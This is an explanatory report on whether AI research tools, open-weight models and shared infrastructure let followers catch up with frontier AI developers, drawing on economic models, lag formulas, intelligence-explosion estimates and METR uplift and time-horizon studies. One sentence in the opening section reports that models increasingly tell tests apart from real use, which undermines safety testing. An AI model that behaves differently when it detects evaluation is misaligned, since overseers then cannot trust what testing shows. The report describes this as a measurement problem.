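# Whether AI tools lower barriers to building frontier AI systems and shorten research-to-deployment lags

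## What it takes to build a frontier system, and where AI can help

A frontier system is an AI model at or near the highest general capability at a given date. Developers working at the frontier are leaders, and those that reach the same capability later are followers. A barrier to entry is anything a newcomer must have before it can build a competitive system, such as computer chips or experienced staff.

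Several of these barriers may now be falling. AI systems write code, run experiments and tune software for AI developers. Anyone can download and modify capable models, and organisations can rent or share computing power. Whether these changes let more organisations work near the frontier and shorten the time from research result to product depends on which steps of development they help with and who gets most of the help.

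### From an idea to a product

Much of the work comes before the training run that produces a released model. Researchers think of a change, such as a new network arrangement or a new mix of training data, and try it on a small scale. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train one small language model as fast as possible, is an example of this work. The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric* that volunteers have made 82 documented improvements since May 2024, cutting the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each one-percent speedup took roughly 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

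A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so developers repeat their tests at larger sizes. These tests take compute, which is calculation measured in operations or chip time. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending and capability, attributes most compute spending at AI companies to experiments. This spending is separate from the final training run, so a newcomer that budgets only for that run will badly underestimate the cost.

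For the final run, developers first collect text, images and other material, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. In pretraining, they pass billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings (its parameters, or weights) to reduce its errors. This requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but few of the behaviours of a useful assistant.

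Post-training supplies those habits. Staff train the model further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, but developers rely on human preferences to judge helpfulness or tone. Someone has to build an environment for each kind of task, which is a practice setting with its own scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues rate post-training as moderately demanding in compute and highly demanding in labour. They also find that post-training and extra computing at the time of use account for a growing share of recent capability gains.

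Developers alternate post-training with testing until the model meets their specification. They test for skill and for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Reliable safety testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Engineers then build a product around the model, with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other software. Every answer the product gives also requires chips, and more of them when the model works through long intermediate steps before replying. The research-to-deployment lag is the time between a research result and its use in a system that people rely on, so it spans this whole process.

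### The inputs, and three ways to borrow them

All of these steps require chips, money, staff, data and know-how. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that acquiring the resources to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Know-how is harder to price. It includes knowing which published ideas work at scale, which experiments failed, and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring large runs as tricky work that depends on rules of thumb and on-the-fly interventions.

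A newcomer can borrow some of this through three channels: AI tools that do research work, open-weight models to build on, and shared infrastructure.

| Step | Heaviest inputs | Help on offer | What a newcomer must still find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Compute, researchers, know-how | Coding agents; open-weight models to test ideas on | Chips for larger tests; judgement about what to try |
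| Data and pretraining | Chips, money, data | A ready-made base model; rented chips | A full training run, if it wants to go beyond that base |
| Post-training | Staff, data, some compute | AI-written environments; AI graders | Staff and compute for its own reinforcement learning |
| Testing | Staff, some compute | Public benchmarks; AI graders | Specialists for safety tests |
| Serving | Chips, engineers | Rented chips; free serving software | Chips in proportion to its users |

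AI tools help with many steps in building a frontier system, but some more than others. The main tool is the coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of officials, academics and researchers from AI companies. It divides AI research into scientist tasks, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which experiments should get compute, and engineer tasks, such as writing code, fixing bugs and watching runs for crashes. At the time, AI was helping mostly with engineer tasks. One company employee at the workshop had used internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself.

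More than a year later, AI agents were still uneven at engineering. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that agents working alone inside the company succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The lowest rate is for a step close to the user, so faster progress in the laboratory need not shorten the final stage of deployment by as much. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at leading companies often work with new models before the public can, which gives those companies a head start with each generation.

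A team can skip pretraining, the step that ties up the most chips at once, by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It can then go straight to post-training, but it can only start from what another developer has chosen to release. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. A team can also train its own model on the outputs of a strong open-weight or closed model, a technique called distillation.

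Shared infrastructure covers software libraries, rented cloud machines and publicly funded computers. With libraries, newcomers don't have to write the basic code for training and serving models. Some developers pretrain on chips rented from a specialised provider, so they pay for use instead of making a huge purchase. The run still needs as many hours of chip time, so renting helps an organisation that lacks a data centre much more than one that lacks money.

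### Four questions that are easy to confuse

A claim that AI "lowers barriers" can be an answer to any of these questions:

- Does a fixed capability, such as the level of last year's best model, get cheaper to build?
- Do followers get closer to a frontier that is itself moving?
- Do research results reach users sooner?
- Does the order of developers change, so that a follower takes the lead?

Better methods can let a follower build a capability that was previously out of reach without helping it catch up with the leader. Suppose a leader has ten units of compute, a follower has one, and some capability takes three units to build. If better methods then triple what every unit can achieve, the capability takes only one unit, and the follower can build it for the first time. But their relative position depends on effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods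 that use it. The leader's effective compute rises from ten to thirty and the follower's from one to three, so the follower still has a tenth as much as the leader.

Epoch AI likewise concludes that, among real companies, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if a technique helps leaders and followers equally. Followers narrow the gap only when they benefit more than leaders do. A free base model might help them do that, because a leader has little use for it. AI research tools could widen the gap, since a company with more chips can run more copies of the best models on its own research.

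A developer can catch up to the frontier without getting results to users any sooner. It may match a leader's model within months while hospitals or banks take years to start using either model. A leader can also turn its experiments into products faster while staying just as far ahead of other developers.

A company that halves its delay behind the leaders is still behind them. Epoch AI considers three ways for a company with little compute to keep up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models. Only faster invention could put the company ahead directly, though catching up would make it easier to overtake the leaders later. Even perfect copying leaves a delay. A company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the rival would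 keep improving during that time.

### How capability is scored

One measure of how far apart AI models are in capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. Any single benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, so Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results: expected score = σ(a × (C − D)). C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 answers 87% of a set of competition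 mathematics problems correctly, and a model at about 135 answers 31%.

The other common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures human time, not how long a model can work unattended, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon may not carry over to other two-hour jobs, because the test tasks are tidy and need little background. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026)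 enlarged its set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Results from the enlarged set are unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' skills relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

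A capability lag is the time between the release of the first model to reach a given score and the release of a follower's model that matches it. OpenAI's closed model o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and has an ECI of 134.67. In the same Epoch AI data, the first open-weight model to pass that score is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 138.04 and came out 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. The lag depends on the score chosen. OpenAI's o1 scored 140.83 on 17 December 2024, and DeepSeek's revised R1 was still short of that 162 days later, at 139.70.

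Such readings can mislead in both directions. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the true lag longer than the chart shows. Release dates also don't show how long a leader had been using a model privately. And a lag in months depends on how fast both sides are growing as well as on the gap between them. If the effective compute of both sides grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gap amounts to twelve months. If growth then speeds up to a hundredfold a year for both, the lag falls to six months even though the gap is still tenfold.

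### Why the best evidence is hard to see

Outsiders can build economic models, test AI systems on research tasks, compare release dates and scores, estimate spending, and study the teams that caught up, but they mostly cannot watch frontier research as it happens. Test results are a weak substitute for direct observation. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks focus on software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas, and that it is unclear how much a high score translates into faster work. A realistic test would need a company's own code, data and records of past experiments, which Toner and colleagues note are proprietary.

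Companies publish some figures about themselves, on terms they choose. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work and takes part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The gap between the two figures shows how much they depend on the definition of "leads".

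Outside inspection has gone furthest at Anthropic, where four METR researchers spent 11 weeks, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), calling the material commercially sensitive and saying it might give others a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic has an obvious interest in secrecy, but if McCandlish is right, knowing how to use AI in research is itself a barrier to entry, and newcomers can't overcome it just by buying the same tools.

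Experts might still disagree after fuller disclosure, because rapid progress on coding fits two different views. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants saw automating coding as a first step that would speed up the automation of everything else. Others thought that AI was taking over the easy tasks first and would soon run into the hard ones.

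## What economic models predict for leaders and followers

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyses how such savings affect developers with different budgets.

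In Pilz and colleagues' model, an investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations of compute, which produce performance p = f_a(b). Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so the performance that a given investment buys, f_a(f_h(i)), rises over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less and more developers can afford it, which they call the access effect. Every developer, including the richest, also gets more performance from a given budget, which they call the performance effect.

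Suppose a model gains a new skill once its performance passes a threshold. The developer with the largest budget trains the first model with that skill. As efficiency improves, a company with a moderate budget can train one too, and eventually an individual can. By then, the richest developer has models with newer skills that nobody else's models have.

This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. Investment in AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors, which widens the gap between leaders and followers. Methods that leaders keep secret also widen it. Releasing model weights narrows it, because others can then skip the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues also foresaw,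 in a footnote, that leaders might use their better models as automated researchers and become more efficient than everyone else.

### Why small budgets might converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink, even if their spending keeps growing much faster than anyone else's. They start from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates compute to performance:

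L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and C is effective compute. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 30% of the loss above 1.7.

They compare two developers that both start with $1,000 of compute. One spends the same amount every year, and the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 a year. Both benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar each year and algorithms that are 2.8 times as efficient. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the large developer's about fourteenfold. Their equation gives these results:

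| Years after the start | Large developer's effective compute, as a multiple of the small one's | Gap in loss | How long ago the large developer was at the small one's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The gap in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because both developers are approaching the same floor. Yet the small developer falls further behind in time, and after twenty years it only matches what the large one built almost a decade earlier. Convergence in loss therefore means that the delay makes less difference, but it doesn't imply a shorter delay.

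Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in real scores. They compared the best models overall with the best that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (word fragments) to use, and found that the gap had narrowed substantially. But a model that is cheap to use may come from a rich developer, so this comparison is weak evidence of who can build one. To compare models by training budget, they had to use model size as a rough substitute for compute, and that gap looked constant or growing. They judged the data inconclusive.

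### Where the two arguments part

Pilz and colleagues accept that a ceiling on useful performance lets others catch up. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by improving on that. The disagreement is over how much of AI has a similar ceiling.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by all three *Meek Models* authors and others, shows that whether followers catch up with leaders depends on the measure. On any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, they converge in the long run. On a score without a limit, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

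The same improvement can look small when measured by success rates on short tasks and large when measured by time horizons. Suppose every step of a long task has to succeed. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing about 690. The success rate per step rises by less than one percentage point, but the task length grows tenfold. This is why Fogelson and colleagues expect success rates on short tasks to converge, and time horizons to keep separating developers with different budgets. An engineer who checks an AI's code every hour may soon find a cheap model good enough, but one who wants to hand over a month of work will keep noticing the difference.

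The convergence argument also depends on better methods reaching small developers. But some methods stay secret, and some save more compute in large models than in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that improvements in pretraining multiply efficiency by 1.5 a year at small scale and by 2.5 a year at the frontier. Fogelson and colleagues reply that small developers still converge with the leaders on measures that have an upper limit, provided that shared progress never stops altogether. Convergence could still take a long time, and the leaders' advantage could grow first.

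A harder problem is that the scaling law describes models learning to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their model holds when AI systems learn from their own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, or from data they generate. Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the work after pretraining, so their model may not apply to an important part of recent progress.

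In competitive fields such as trading or litigation, a slightly better model may also win most of the reward. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers that divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to win head-to-head comparisons. If extra investment brings diminishing returns, developers can quickly catch up on skills where they lag, and many end up near the frontier. Raman and colleagues found this pattern on LM Arena, where users vote between models' answers. Developers improved most in their weaker categories but kept distinct strengths. Such votes may still not reveal large differences on long tasks, where Fogelson and colleagues expect budgets to matter most.

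The convergence argument is most convincing for uses in which a model can become good enough. It is a much weaker reason to expect small developers to reach the frontier, because the frontier is by definition the best that anyone can build.

### The capability lag as a formula

A simple formula connects the gap in effective compute to the capability lag. Suppose the leader has R times the follower's effective compute, and both grow by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower's effective compute has grown by g^t. It reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R, so

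lag in years = log R / log g

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates g by multiplying three annual gains: 1.5 times from better chips, 2.5 times from higher investment and 3 times from better algorithms. The product is 11.25, rounded down to 10 to be conservative. With a tenfold gap (R = 10) and g = 10, the lag is log 10 / log 10 = 1 year. The lag is sensitive to g. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. At the top of that range, g is about 38 and the lag for the same gap is less than eight months.

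If the follower alone becomes five times as efficient, perhaps by training on the leader's outputs, the ratio falls from 10 to 2 and the lag falls to log 2 / log 10 years, or 3.6 months. This reduction happens only once, so the follower needs another gain that the leader doesn't share to get any closer.

The lag can also shrink without the follower catching up. If R stays at 10 and g rises to 100 for both developers, the lag falls to six months. AI research tools would have that effect if they tripled the speed of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency grew 27-fold a year instead of threefold, while chips and investment grew as before. A shorter lag in the release record is therefore weak evidence that AI tools help followers more than leaders.

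The outcome is very different if only the leader speeds up. Suppose its effective compute starts growing a hundredfold a year while the follower's still grows tenfold:

| Years after the leader speeds up | Leader's effective compute, as a multiple of the follower's | Lag visible in past releases | Time the follower needs to match the leader's newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 months | 12 months |
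| 1 | 100 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 1,000 | 18 months | 36 months |
| 3 | 10,000 | 24 months | 48 months |

The visible lag doesn't change during the first year, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. Comparing release dates can therefore show the leader's acceleration only after a delay about as long as the original lag.

A temporary head start also has a lasting effect on the lag. If the follower gets the same tools one year after the leader, both then grow a hundredfold a year and the lag settles at twelve months. If both had received the tools at the start, the lag would have fallen to six months.

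### Spillovers from the leader

The formula treats each developer's growth as its own, but followers also learn from leaders. A spillover is a gain to one developer from knowledge that another paid to produce. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds spillovers to a model of a leader and a follower:

follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

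δ is the share of the gap that spillovers close each month, about a tenth in Gan's example. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from spillovers. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would still need twelve months to catch up, because it would have less to learn as the gap closed. With as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months. These numbers are illustrative, and Gan took the six and twelve months from a published scenario and fitted the spillover rate to them.

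In this equation, spillovers stop when the gap reaches zero, so a follower can overtake the leader only through its own research. Spillovers also limit how far a leader can pull away at a steady speed. A faster leader widens the gap, but a wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so the gap stops growing once the extra spillovers offset the difference in speed. This limit disappears if the leader keeps accelerating. A leader that hides its methods well enough to reduce δ raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

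### Better AI as a source of better AI

A leader might keep accelerating because of a feedback loop. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and those models help researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would sustain an acceleration by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition is that three responses, multiplied together, exceed 1:

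- how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when models become more capable
- how much capability grows when algorithms become more efficient

They set the first response at 1, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. They base the third response on the relation between compute and ECI scores, which implies that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points in turn double research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by about 15%.

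Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point, even using the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic engineers reported, which is probably too high. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so each round of the loop is weaker than the last. They think the return per point has been increasing and may soon pass the threshold.

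Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two things that have to improve for AI-driven research to keep accelerating. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI work each chip produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. When capability improves alone, the same chips are spread over more tasks and do less work on each. Tadepalli ran simulations that varied his uncertain inputs, and acceleration sustained itself in 49% of them. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%.

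In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a later stage, when AI does all the research. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort, where any value above 1 means progress accelerates. If returns stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. This is compatible with the 9% figure because that figure describes people working with AI tools.

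All of these calculations model a single developer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a common belief that once AI systems do the research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow. That is plausible for the gap in capability, but the time lag need not grow. Suppose two developers have identical, fixed supplies of chips and staff, but one started six months earlier. If neither learns from the other, the second follows the same path and stays exactly six months behind, even during an intelligence explosion. A six-month lead gives the first developer about three times as much effective compute as the second when growth is tenfold a year, and ten times as much when it is a hundredfold. Faster growth therefore widens the capability gap without changing the delay. For the delay to grow, the leader needs another advantage, such as more chips or tools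 that it keeps to itself.

### Bottlenecks

Even very good AI tools speed up only the work they can do. Suppose AI does half of a project's work ten times faster and the other half takes as long as before. A project of 100 days then takes 50 + 5 = 55 days, so the whole goes about 1.8 times faster. If AI did its half instantly, the project would still take 50 days, and the speed-up could never exceed 2. The general rule is

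overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

where s is the share of the work that AI does and k is how many times faster it does that share. Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress, as in the example with g = 100, would require AI to do about three quarters of the work ten times faster.

The bottleneck may be training time and compute rather than human work. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that long training runs can take three months or more, and that experiments need compute however quickly an AI system can write the code. They also list diminishing returns as a friction, because researchers find the easy improvements first and may duplicate each other's work. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

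Bottlenecks limit how far a leader can get ahead by using better tools. If its AI does half the work ten times faster and a follower's AI does the same half only five times faster, the overall speed-ups are about 1.8 and 1.7. The difference between their tools matters more as AI takes over more of the work. When AI does 95% of it, the speed-ups are about 6.9 and 4.2.

### Can AI labour replace chips?

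For a developer with few chips, the most important bottleneck is experiment compute. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, H is labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a cost-minimising company raises its compute per researcher by σ%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research effort. If σ is 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

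If compute stays fixed, both inputs have equal weight and labour increases 100-fold, research effort rises 35-fold when σ is 2.58, tenfold when it is 1, and only twofold when it is 0.5. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, the formula matches the bottleneck arithmetic for a half-automated project.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. A second version gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would make the inputs almost perfect complements.

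The two versions make different assumptions about what researchers need from compute. The baseline assumes they need operations. These became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many more that compute took a growing share of spending, as happens when buyers can replace a more expensive input with a cheaper one. The second version assumes researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest frontier model. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. Spending still shifted towards compute, which suggests that companies could not use more staff in place of experiments.

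The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The baseline estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, just on the complements side of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which describes the findings as inconclusive in its paper.

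Evidence on how well small experiments predict results at large scale would settle the matter. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that further research might improve the method. Better extrapolation would reduce a developer's need for frontier-sized experiments.

The answer determines what cheap AI labour would do for a follower with few chips. Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and the follower has one. At first each has one unit of labour, and then AI gives each of them 100. With equal weights on both inputs, the production function gives the leader's research effort as a multiple of the follower's:

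| Elasticity of substitution | One unit of labour each | 100 units of labour each |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 9.2 |

If labour can replace chips, AI labour nearly eliminates the leader's advantage, because a follower can make up for having fewer chips with better ideas and more careful experiments. If labour can't replace chips, AI labour makes the leader's advantage five times as large. Before AI, the leader had more chips than its staff could use well. With AI labour it can use them all, while the follower has too few chips to keep most of its AI researchers busy.

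Both rows assume that the two developers have equal amounts of AI labour, which favours the follower. AI labour runs on chips, so the leader, which has more compute, can run more of it. A leader with ten times as much compute and AI labour as the follower has ten times the research effort, whatever the elasticity.

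## Experiments and tests of AI doing AI research

How far AI labour could make up for a shortage of researchers or chips depends on how much research AI can do. Economic models have to assume that amount, while experimenters try to measure it in two ways. Some experiments compare how long people take to do work with and without AI tools to find the uplift, which is how many times more a person or team gets done with AI help. Others have AI agents work alone and compare their results with people's.

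### Timing developers at work

The best-known timing experiment, now dated, is METR's study of experienced open-source developers working on their own projects between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Random assignment should spread easy and hard tasks evenly between the two conditions, so a difference in average time reflects the tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer.

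On average, the developers thought AI was saving them about a fifth of their time when it was adding about a fifth. METR later noted that they had overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. This is a reason to be wary of anyone's estimate of how much AI speeds up their own work, including estimates from surveys of AI company staff.

The slowdown itself is harder to generalise from. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates what other researchers might find if they repeated the trial and the effect varied as much between studies as it does in medicine and economics. Plausible results ranged from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. An average slowdown was still more likely than an average speed-up, with a probability between 66% and 79%, but a trial of sixteen people could not rule out large gains for others.

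METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were spreading among open-source developers. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), making them about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

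METR believes the true savings were larger, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR offered $50 an hour for work of their own choosing. That was down from $150 in the first trial, and the lower rate probably put some people off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

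A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which AI is most useful. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial includes only the other eight and measures a saving of 10%.

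Timing had also become unreliable because some developers ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models probably speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

Both trials provide limited evidence on whether AI lowers barriers, even if there had been full cooperation, because all the participants were experienced programmers working on their existing projects. Newcomers might gain more from AI because it supplies knowledge that experts already have, or less because they are worse at noticing when it is wrong.

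METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further). METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so no one had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

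This figure measures the gain from using a newer model, so it is relevant to the head start that companies get by using their own models before release. If the same ratio held across research, a company limited to the older model would need almost twice as much staff time to make the same progress. But the figure comes from one optimisation task with a clear score, and METR described the exercise as a pilot.

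### What a survey can add

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. METR asked separately about speed and value, which can differ. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but the display may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

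Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents estimated their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial measured a slowdown during the period that includes that month. Although the trial involved different people doing different work, it shows how easily such estimates can be wrong. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

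The sample was not representative either. METR found many respondents through its own network, GitHub and social media, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part.

A survey like this is more useful for comparing groups or dates than for measuring uplift, because the differences may still be real if everyone exaggerates by a similar amount. People reported larger gains if they used AI heavily, had more experience with it or worked at startups. The startup result would fit the idea that AI helps small companies most. The experience result suggests a new barrier, since newcomers would have to learn to use the tools well to get their full benefit. Both interpretations assume that all groups exaggerate about equally, but startup employees may simply be more enthusiastic.

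### Agents working alone

Tests of agents working alone avoid the problem of self-reports. In March 2025, METR put the agents' time horizon at about an hour and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

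Horizons this long are difficult to calibrate because someone has to measure how long people take on the tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the task set it introduced in January 2026, and it estimated the rest. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that rerunning the agent after a failure will eventually work. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed on every attempt at another third.

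In its November tests, METR also gave models work that a program can't score. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Such tasks matter a great deal to a newcomer, which has to decide what to work on before an agent can do the work.

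AI agents perform much worse on real jobs than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take people two to four hours, even though public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmark scores give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. A specialist who knows a company's code may finish in one hour a job that takes METR's contractors several, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside the company. Naam says this might explain up to a tenfold difference, which would still leave a large gap.

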